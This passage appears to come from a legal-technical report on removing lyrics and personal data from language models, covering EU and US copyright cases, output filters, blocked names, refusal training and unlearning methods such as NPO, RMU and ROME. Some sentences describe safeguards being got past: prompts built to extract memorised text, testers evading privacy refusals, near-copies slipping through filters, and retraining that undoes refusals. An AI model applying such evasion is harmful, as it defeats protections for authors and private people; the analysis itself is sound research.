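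It is uncertain how far this would help OpenAI in Munich. The Munich judges also accepted that the exception can cover copies made for training, but they refused to extend it to a lyric that remains in the weights. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses the trained model separately when considering whether training involves acts of reproduction. Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional, and the Court's press release mentions no conclusion about the weights. If the Court follows his advice on admissibility, it will leave the question of the weights for a later case, which the Munich appeal court could refer to it.

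The rest of the opinion concerns answers that Gemini bases on retrieval. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises the two situations in which, under Szpunar's test, a publisher's reproduction right can be at stake. In the first, the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. In the second, the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The right does not cover facts, so a chatbot may report the woman's fraud conviction from a newspaper without infringing the newspaper's right, although data protection law may still forbid it.

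In Szpunar's view, the chatbot's provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Good countermeasures, including output suppression, could therefore protect a provider from liability for an occasional failure, unless its business depends on giving users the text. Cornelißen points out that the opinion does not specify which measures would be suitable, and suggests instructions against quoting, length limits and a comparison with the original article.

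A similar rule for lyrics would give companies a good reason to maintain their filters. It would not settle whether the weights contain a copy, since it concerns responsibility for the model's answers. The filters would also have to catch short fragments, because the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (C-5/08, 2009) that eleven consecutive words can be a protected part of a work if they express the author's own creation.

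The opinion does not bind the Court. Its judges have begun their deliberations and have not announced a date for the judgment.

### Takedown notices in the United States

An American songwriter who finds her lyric on a video site would normally send a takedown notice under section 512 of the Copyright Act. The notice must identify the work and the infringing material, and give enough information for the site to find the material. Section 512 protects several types of online service from damages for their users' infringement, but a hosting site keeps that protection only if it responds to valid notices by quickly removing the material or disabling access to it.

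This procedure suits a file with an address. The songwriter can send the link to a page that shows her lyric, and an employee can take the page down without affecting the rest of the site. If the lyric is inside a language model, she has no address to send and the company has no single item to remove.

The protection for hosting is also limited to material that a service stores "at the direction of a user". The developer itself chose the training data and created the weights, so it would have difficulty claiming that it stores them at a user's direction. It therefore probably can't rely on section 512 to protect the model, and the songwriter can't use the section to force a change to the weights. She would have to bring an ordinary infringement claim.

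Section 512 may still help her in two situations. If somebody uploads a model's weights to a hosting platform, the platform can treat the entire model as the infringing material and take it down. This is a drastic response to one lyric, and the platform would have to judge for itself whether the weights contain the lyric. Section 512 also covers search tools that link to infringing pages, so a notice might remove a lyric page from the results a chatbot retrieves.

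Even when a service such as a video site hosts a file, the law lets it disable access instead of removing the file. A company that blocks the lyric in its chatbot would have a weak legal defence if it argued that it had done the same. Congress wrote that rule for services that host other people's material, and the songwriter's complaint is about a copy that the company made for its own use.

### How American courts have treated output safeguards

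American courts have mostly discussed filters when deciding whether training is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A filter can affect several of these factors. For example, a model that never shows a lyric to users is less likely to replace the songwriter's sales or licences.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup took it for granted that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books, and still held that the training was fair use. The authors did not allege that Claude had given infringing text to any user. Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the user and the model to stop such text from getting out, and compared this with the limits on the snippets that Google Books shows. If users had received infringing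 text, he wrote, the authors would have had a different case. (The parties later settled over Anthropic's collection of pirated books, which Alsup had treated separately.)

Because the filter in *Bartz* kept infringing text from reaching users, the court could consider training by itself. The filter did not show that the weights were free of copies.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, again on fair use. Meta had further trained its Llama models to avoid repeating text from their training data. Even with prompts designed to defeat these measures, the experts could get the models to produce no more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. This helped Meta because a model that produces so little of a book can't substitute for buying it.

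The evidence in *Kadrey* concerned only the plaintiffs' own books. An author whose novel could be extracted from a model almost in full, as *Harry Potter* was, would bring very different evidence. Chhabria also stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and thought other authors might succeed with better evidence.

*Concord v. Anthropic* is closer to the songwriter's situation. In 2023, music publishers sued Anthropic over at least 500 songs and complained that Claude reproduced their lyrics. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards and apply similar ones to new models. The publishers could report failures of the safeguards to Anthropic, which had to investigate and respond. The agreement created a kind of notice procedure for lyrics but did not require anyone to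 remove them from the model's weights.

The agreement left open whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar the company from doing so while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and the scope of the order they wanted was unclear. She did not decide whether the training was lawful or whether the weights contained lyrics.

The US Copyright Office gave safeguards a similar role in its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training. It thought the amount a developer copies may weigh less against fair use if effective measures limit what the model can output. It also thought that copying a model's weights could infringe if they retain substantial protected expression. The report does not bind courts, but under its reasoning a filter could help a developer justify a copy and would not remove it.

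By August 2026, more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending in the United States. Lemley and Cooper report that American courts had still not addressed whether a model is a copy. Judges had generally rejected the simpler claim that training a model on protected works is enough to make it an infringing derivative work. Claims about particular outputs have had more success. In two 2025 decisions, for example, judges in New York refused to dismiss claims that OpenAI's models produced text substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works.

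### Whether suppression could end the copy

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". An MP3 file on a disk easily qualifies, because a machine can play the music from it. Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful for language models, because courts have never had to decide whether a stored object is a copy when it might or might not produce the work.

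They predict that courts will take a functional approach, treating a model as containing a copy of the lyric only if it is "straightforward to extract" the lyric in the model's outputs. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but call it unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Besides Meta, Lemley has represented Anthropic in *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

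The prediction is narrower than the position Cooper took with Grimmelmann, under which a model is a copy of a work if a near-exact reconstruction can be obtained from it by any means. Suppose a technician could recover the lyric only by running a specially designed program on the weights for a week. The model has memorised the lyric and is a copy of it under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, but it probably isn't a copy under the predicted test, because the extraction isn't straightforward.

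The predicted test would plainly cover a model that prints the lyric when a user types its title, but not one that would print it only after more attempts than anyone could make. In cases between these, a court would have to consider how many attempts were needed, how much of the lyric the prompt already contained and how skilled the user was. A company could respond by making extraction harder, and the test would seem to reward it for suppression.

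Whether a filter would be enough depends on what the court examines. If it examines the chatbot as customers use it, a dependable filter makes the lyric difficult to extract, and the company could argue that it no longer has a copy in any sense that matters. A court that cares about function might be sympathetic to this argument, since the lyric does its author little commercial harm as long as nobody can extract it.

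The test is better read as applying to the weights without the software around them. If it applied only to the chatbot, the same file of weights would be a copy when run without a filter but not when run with one, and its status could change during an outage. An MP3 file is still a copy when it is in a locked folder. The company can also run its own model without the filter at any time, so extraction remains straightforward for it.

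A company has a stronger argument that its model no longer contains a copy if the suppression changes the weights. If the company trains the model further until even a person with the file can't easily extract the lyric, then under the predicted test the lyric might no longer be in the model as a matter of law, even if traces of it remain. If somebody later published an easy way to recover the lyric, the unchanged weights could become a copy again. The Munich court's approach might lead to similar disputes, since its judges inferred from how easily the lyrics came out that the model contained them.

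When a developer releases its weights for download, only changes of this kind could make the lyric hard to extract. If the lyric stays easy to extract, every download could distribute another copy of it.

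## Output filters and refusals

A chatbot usually combines a model with other software, which can check the question before it reaches the model (an input filter) and the answer before it reaches the user (an output filter). The developer can also add written instructions to every conversation, or train the model to refuse certain requests. None of these measures necessarily removes the woman's conviction or the songwriter's lyric from the model's weights.

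All output filters and refusal methods make two kinds of error. They block some harmless answers (over-blocking) and let some unwanted ones through (under-blocking). Developers can often reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

### Blocked names

The simplest filter searches each prompt and answer for names on a list. If it finds one, the user gets an error message or a stock reply.

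In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT had such a list. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. The error also appeared when users asked for David Mayer's name indirectly, which suggests that the software checked answers as well as prompts.

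Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* listed six names that ChatGPT blocked and tried to explain why. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's false statements about him, and a Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name about a month later. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection official, had described online how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Techdirt inferred that OpenAI had handled Scorza's erasure request by filtering out his name.

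OpenAI explained very little. According to Mind Matters, the company confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer" and said that ChatGPT may withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It is still unclear which David Mayer the tools were protecting. Techdirt's best guess was a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant, while others suspected an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune. Within days ChatGPT could print the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names were still blocked.

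Every other David Mayer couldn't use the chatbot for any task that involved his own name. Similarly, if the company blocks the name of the woman with the fraud conviction, a dentist who shares that name can't get help with a letter to patients that she has signed. But a user who asks about the sports club's treasurer without naming her may still learn about the prison sentence.

The company could narrow the rule so that it blocks an answer only if the name and the word "fraud" both appear. The dentist could then write most of her letters. But the narrower rule would miss an answer based on the news report that described the crime as swindling customers. Adding "swindling" would fix that case, but the company would still have to guess the next synonym. The rule would also block a sentence stating that the dentist has never committed fraud.

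### Matching protected texts

A lyric is easier to match than a fact because its wording is fixed. The company can store the lyric, compare each answer with it, and block any answer that shares a long enough run of text.

In an early example of an output filter, GitHub's code-completion tool Copilot let users block suggestions that matched public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for a match at roughly 150 characters. That would be too long for songs, because eleven consecutive words, which can be enough for protection under EU copyright law, usually take up less than half that length.

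Ippolito and colleagues compared two ways to build a matching filter. The first checks each complete answer, discards it if it matches, and has the model generate another. This fails when the model assigns the memorised text such a high probability that every new attempt produces the same words, leaving the user with no answer. It can also miss an answer that begins with memorised text and then diverges from it.

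MemFree is an output filter that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens from the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The forbidden sequences are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags others by mistake. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, the full table took up 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only sequences that were repeated in the training data, which a model is more likely to memorise, reduced the table to 1.6 gigabytes.

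In the main experiments, the table held only sequences that appeared at least ten times. The songwriter's much-reprinted lyric would qualify, but a sentence from one of the three news pages probably would not.

MemFree blocked every listed sequence, as its designers promised. It also made the output of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, much less similar to the training text. But some outputs were still copies to any human reader, differing from the original by a spelling mistake, a punctuation mark or an "&" in place of "and". Copilot's filter also let through near-copies, with different capitals or spacing, even when the prompts were ordinary. In models without a filter, the researchers found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones.

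Suppose the second verse of the lyric has 50 tokens and the filter blocks any run of ten tokens that matches it. The model writes nine correct tokens, the filter forces a different tenth, and the model returns to the lyric. If this repeats to the end of the verse, the filter changes only five tokens and leaves 90% of the verse intact. The output contains no forbidden sequence, but the songwriter would recognise it at once, and a court might well find it substantially similar.

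The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the limitation comes from exact matching, so it applies to newer models too. A developer can shorten the forbidden run to five tokens, but then the filter starts to block common phrases that happen to occur in songs. The developer can also have the filter block approximate matches. Ippolito and colleagues measured these with a standard score for overlapping word sequences, but warned that it both overcounts and undercounts copying, so a filter built on it could block a good deal of original text.

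Matching also doesn't depend on who is asking. A filter that reliably blocks the lyric will block it even when the songwriter pastes it in and asks the chatbot to check the rhymes.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. It scores a prompt or a draft answer, for example giving it 0.93 for "reveals a private person's criminal record". The surrounding software then blocks any text that scores above the developer's chosen threshold. A classifier can recognise that "she went to prison for swindling customers" concerns a conviction, even when no blocklist contains those words.

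Because nearly all conversations are harmless, even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, of which 100 reveal something that a person has asked the company to hide. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Each day it misses five disclosures, blocks 95 answers correctly, and blocks about 1,000 by mistake, so more than nine in ten of the blocked answers are harmless.

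*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, recommends filtering outputs by general rules rather than by a "blacklist" of the people who have made requests. Software would detect names and other personal details in an answer and replace them with neutral labels, wherever the product isn't supposed to output personal data. One of the guidance's examples is an AI model for insurers, trained on real claims, whose answers reveal how much a claimant received. Insurers would probably lose little if the software replaced claimants' names.

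The approach is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has to name public figures such as ministers and footballers. For each name, the classifier would need to decide whether the public has good reason to ask about that person, much as the Court of Justice did in *Google Spain* for notices about the auction of one man's property.

Copyright's test of substantial similarity is just as hard to automate. Cooper and colleagues point out that a technique for suppressing one picture of Mickey Mouse may not work on another, let alone on pictures of other Disney characters.

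### Instructions and refusal training

Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is text from the developer that the software places before the user's first message. It could tell the model not to discuss the woman's conviction. This instruction makes a disclosure less likely, but no separate step checks the answer. Cooper and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise, and the instructions may not work at all. They also scale badly, because ten thousand requests would put ten thousand names at the top of every conversation.

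Some researchers avoid the long list by adding an instruction only when needed. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes systems that keep the forget set in a retrieval index. When a question touches on that data, the software uses the match to write a confidentiality instruction for the model. This keeps the prompts short, but the company must hold a permanent, searchable copy of what the person wanted it to erase.

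Refusal training trains the model itself to follow the instruction to refuse. The developer collects questions about the forbidden subject, pairs each with a reply such as "I don't know", and trains the model until it gives that reply. No outside program checks the user's question or the model's answer. This training changes the weights, but Ren and colleagues, like Cooper and colleagues, class it as suppression.

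A model trained to refuse has an advantage over a list of blocked words because it may also refuse forbidden questions phrased in ways the developer didn't think of. But it may also refuse permitted questions that resemble the forbidden ones.

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when that information is available online. For Deep Research, it added new training data on privacy and a blocklist outside the model. It then tested the safeguards on 200 machine-written prompts and 55 examples that staff prepared by hand. Outside testers, whose brief included personal information, still got past some of the model's refusals.

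Later in 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card acknowledged that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures what the user wants. OpenAI was moving from refusals to "safe-completions", which answer as much of a question as is safe. The card's examples are biology and cybersecurity, but the idea also suits the woman's case, where a chatbot could describe the sports club's history and leave out what happened to its treasurer.

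### What filters do well

A company can add a name to an output filter in minutes, well within the GDPR's one-month deadline. The CNIL suggests grouping erasure requests for the next scheduled retraining and using filters in the meantime.

An output filter checks the finished text whatever its source, so it also covers what a chatbot finds through a web search. This matters more as products come to rely on search. OpenAI's privacy concern about Deep Research was that it could piece together facts about a person from many websites. A filter can also block a phone number that the model has produced by chance.

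Anyone with access to the product can test a filter without understanding the model's weights, but the test needs to be large. If a safeguard passed all 255 prompts in a set the size of OpenAI's, its true failure rate could still be slightly above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would allow more than ten thousand failures in a million such requests. This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users ask.

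OpenAI can easily undo a mistaken block, as the return of "David Mayer" showed, but it can also remove a block that someone still wants. It gave The Independent no explanation for the change. If OpenAI took a person's name off the list without telling her, she could find out only by continuing to ask the chatbot about herself.

### Lists, new products and downloaded weights

A name filter relies on a list of everyone who has asked the company to hide something. That list would be valuable to a blackmailer, and the CNIL expects companies to secure it. Companies can store coded fingerprints instead of names, but someone who obtained both the list and the program that checks it could still test whether a given name was there. Filters for creative works also have to store information about what they block. Cooper and colleagues note that a filter needs information about Spiderman to recognise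 him, so information about him stays in the system even if the developer has removed every trace of him from the model.

The filter's behaviour can also reveal who is on the list. The CNIL warns that a blacklist changes the pattern of a model's answers, which may let outsiders work out who has objected. In the ChatGPT case this took no technical skill. The error messages led journalists and conspiracy theorists to speculate about complaints by six people. One of them, Zittrain, had never asked for a block, according to Techdirt. If the chatbot crashed at the woman's name, her neighbours would learn that there was something to look for. A reply that treats her like any other unknown person would protect her better.

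A filter covers only the products the company has attached it to. When the company releases a new model, a voice assistant or a version for other businesses, someone has to connect the list again and check that it still works. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers, the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), covers new products as well as new models. Anthropic may change its safeguards as long as they do not become materially less effective, though the agreement sets no measure of effectiveness. Anthropic may also respond to a reported failure by stating that it will not fix it, and the publishers can then go back to the court.

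That reporting procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit. The suit was still running in March 2026, when the publishers asked the court to reject Anthropic's fair use defence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*. A songwriter outside the case has no such agreement and would have to check for herself whether each new product reproduces her lyric.

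Filters may also be missing when a company builds on somebody else's model. The CNIL observes that the most robust filters are part of the system around a model, and wants the model's provider to give its customers the means to run them. A provider can require a known customer to run filters by contract, but has much less influence over an anonymous person who downloads a model such as Apertus. The download does include any refusal training, which is part of the weights, but whoever has the weights can train the model again, which may undo it.

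## Changing the weights: approximate unlearning and fact editing

A developer who wants to do more than block the songwriter's lyric can try to change the weights that produce it. Approximate unlearning does this through further training, and fact editing through a small calculated change to one part of the model. Both take far less computation than retraining, but they usually don't guarantee that the information is gone, and researchers have recovered supposedly deleted information from models changed in these ways.

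### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text in the forget set. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the text that followed it in the training data, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that text. Training minimises a loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model finds the text likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

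$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In words, it makes the correct continuations in the forget set $F$ as improbable as possible, on average.

But this quantity has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of the lyric's second verse from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-40}$ makes no practical difference, but it improves the score as much as the reduction from 1 to $10^{-20}$ did. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed with a simple classifier that each step still changes the weights by about the same amount long after the model has stopped predicting the right answer. A language model uses the same weights for every other text, and they call the resulting damage catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, gradient ascent did best after six steps and then got much worse, and they found no pattern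 that would tell a developer when to stop.

The damage can be severe even when the forget set is small. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), gradient ascent on 20 questions and answers about one invented author cut a model's accuracy on general knowledge by 61 percentage points, to 22%.

Developers therefore usually add a second term that protects the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

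Ren and colleagues describe two common choices for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which continues to train the model on what it should remember. The other penalises the model when its predictions on that text diverge from the original model's. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of retention relative to forgetting.

The two terms often pull the same weights in opposite directions. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found that alternating between forgetting steps and retaining steps could still ruin an image generator. They build on gradient surgery, which removes from each step the part that conflicts with the other goal. Their version also trains the model to bring the two directions closer to right angles, and it unlearned much faster than earlier gradient surgery. They tested it on whole classes of pictures, such as a digit or a breed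 of dog, which is very different from removing one sentence in a newspaper.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy changes the forgetting term itself. They started from preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on pairs of good and bad answers, and kept only the bad ones. The negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

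where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss is large while the model still finds the forget text about as likely as the original model did. As the probability falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it can't go any lower.

Each forgetting step is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

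The weight starts at 1 and falls as unlearning makes the text less likely. Suppose the original model prints the 50-token second verse with probability 0.61, and unlearning has reduced the average probability per token to 0.4. The probability of the whole verse is then about $10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a typical value, $W$ is about 0.02, so the unlearning gradient for the verse is about a fiftieth as strong as under gradient ascent. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

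NPO slows the drift from the original weights but doesn't stop it. For a simple statistical model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from those weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. But *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does.

After NPO with a retain term, a model typically answers questions about the forget set in fluent sentences with the wrong details. A model never trained on the data would do much the same, and the wrong details are harmless when they concern an invented author. For the woman, they could be worse than the original problem, because a chatbot that used to answer that a court convicted her of fraud might now answer that it was assault. The GDPR's accuracy principle would apply to that answer too. Training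 the model to reply "I don't know" avoids inventing details, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to give that reply to common-sense questions.

### Scrambling the model's representations

Gradient ascent and NPO target the model's output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a representation, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. RMU makes these numbers useless for text on the forbidden subject.

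Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the representation of token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ the same thing in the original model. Before unlearning starts, the program picks a random direction $u$ and a scale $c$, and keeps both fixed. It then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right],$$

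where $R$ is the retain set, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term drags every token of the forget text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers have little to work with. The second keeps the representations of other text where they were.

The method was meant to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer system. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%, it reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the method was not meant to remove.

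Later work has tried to make the scrambling more precise. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes an adaptive version that adjusts $c$ to the size of the representation it is changing. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU disturbs all features of a text alike, including those that harmless knowledge depends on. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it aims to control what the model does with the knowledge without removing its internal traces.

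RMU seems poorly suited to the woman's case. Biology is a large subject with its own vocabulary, but her three news pages use mostly ordinary words about courts, money and a sports club. Thoroughly scrambling the model's internal representations of such text could also make it worse at handling other court reports.

### TOFU and its invented authors

Researchers can rarely compare an unlearned model with one trained without the data, because retraining costs too much. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and the researchers fine-tuned small models on all of them. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, the researchers could also train a comparison model without the data on those authors.

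For each question $q$ they calculate a truth ratio, which compares several wrong answers $\hat a$ with a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for answer length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones, even if it no longer uses the original wording. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios of the unlearned model and the comparison model could come from the same distribution. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and anything above 0.05 counts as a pass. A separate score, model utility, combines results on real authors, facts about the world and the remaining invented authors.

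The first results were poor. None of the four methods reached a forget quality above 0.01 when used to make Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, forget two invented authors. With more authors to forget, the models that came close to forgetting them were unusable, and one answer ended in "running running running". Gradient ascent with a retain term did the most damage to knowledge of the other invented authors, less to knowledge of real authors, and hardly any to knowledge of world facts.

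NPO did much better a few months later. With a retain term, it was the only method that passed the test for 20 authors while largely preserving the model's abilities. After Zhang and colleagues tuned the balance between the two terms, it also passed when the model had to forget 50% or 90% of the authors, with a utility score above 0.55.

A pass is limited evidence because it means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models. A difference is harder to find with a small forget set, and two authors supply only 40 questions. The invented authors also entered the model in a short final round of training, and the researchers knew exactly which texts mentioned them, whereas the woman's conviction entered during the main training run, among trillions of tokens.

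### MUSE and the cost to the rest of the model

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights, using real texts from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table shows some of the news results, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the true text or answer. "Retain training" means ordinary training on the retain set, and "retain penalty" means the penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions.

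| Model | Repeats forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO + retain penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

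The right target is the retrained model's score, which is above zero because some answers are easy to guess. Without retain training, gradient ascent and NPO score zero on the forgotten articles only because they have destroyed the model. The result for NPO with retain training matters most for the woman's case. The model almost stopped repeating the articles but could still answer most of the questions about them. That might satisfy the songwriter but not the woman, because she wants the fact itself removed.

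Another method, the task vector, trains the model further on the forget set, measures how the weights move, and shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. It barely changed how much of the news articles the model repeated.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell that the unlearned articles had been in the training set. After most methods, an outsider could. Some methods left the model's probabilities for the articles suspiciously high, while others pushed them far below those for news outside the training set, which reveals the articles' presence just as well. On news, gradient ascent alone came close to passing this test, but it left the model useless.

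When the researchers unlearned four batches of news one after another, the model's remaining abilities tended to fall with each batch. They also fell more when the forget set was larger. A company that answers each request within the GDPR's one-month deadline therefore risks gradually degrading its model. Saving up requests keeps people waiting and leaves more to unlearn at once.

### Newer methods and a limit

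*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) applies unlearning only to selected tokens so that the model forgets less. This makes sense for a news report in which the model needs to forget "fraud" but not "the court heard that".

RELOAD tackles an awkward feature of all the methods so far, which is that they need the forget set. A company that wants to unlearn the woman's three pages has to keep them until it has finished, and Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that this can take months if it handles requests in batches. RELOAD relies on a simple subtraction. The gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss, and the gradient for the whole training set is the sum of those for its parts. So

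$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(F) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(D) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(D \setminus F).$$

If the developer saved the first term on the right at the end of training, it can delete the pages at once and still work out which way to move the weights. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, and then trains on retained data. On Llama-2-7B, it unlearned invented people from TOFU in under eight minutes, using less than 7% of the weights and less than 0.025% of the retain set. But the saved gradient is derived from the woman's data. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing records from it would be hard in practice, but don't claim it is impossible.

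Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term use only the model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this cannot always work. Consider a simple learner that stores only the smallest number in its training data. It stores 3 whether it is trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. After forgetting the 3, it should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the original model is identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which number is right. The developer must either keep other data or build a model that stores more than it needs to, even though the aim is privacy. The proof covers simple learners and doesn't measure how badly a language model would fail, but it explains why retained data can be necessary.

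### Editing one fact with ROME

Fact editing grew out of research into where models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) concluded that certain middle layers supply much of what a model recalls about a person or thing when it processes the last token of the name. Its editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats part of such a layer as a store of keys and values. That part takes in a key $k$, a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$. The output $v = Wk$ is the value, which carries the model's information about the subject.

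To edit the woman's conviction, the developer first needs her key, $k_*$. The program runs her name through the model after various short random texts and averages the inputs to the chosen layer. Next it searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model complete "was convicted of" with a new ending, while changing as little as possible about how it describes her otherwise. Finally it writes the pair into the layer:

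$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the developer estimates from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by her key shows that the edit works:

$$\hat W k_* = W k_* + (v_* - W k_*) = v_*.$$

For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with hers. The change is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

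The formula creates two difficulties for an erasure request. The key comes from the name, so a dentist with the same name would have nearly the same key and get much the same edit. ROME also can only replace a value, not delete it, so the developer has to choose what the model should say instead. Naming another crime would be defamatory, and answering "nothing" would be untrue. The best choice may be a vague ending that would fit anybody.

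ROME suits corrections better, such as the date of birth in the Austrian complaint about ChatGPT, because there is a correct value to write.

### What the edit leaves behind

The 2022 experiments replaced true facts with false ones in GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in nearly every case when the prompt used the original wording, and in 96.4% of cases when it used a paraphrase. For facts about similar subjects, the correct answer was still the more likely one in 75.4% of cases, slightly below the 78.1% before the edit.

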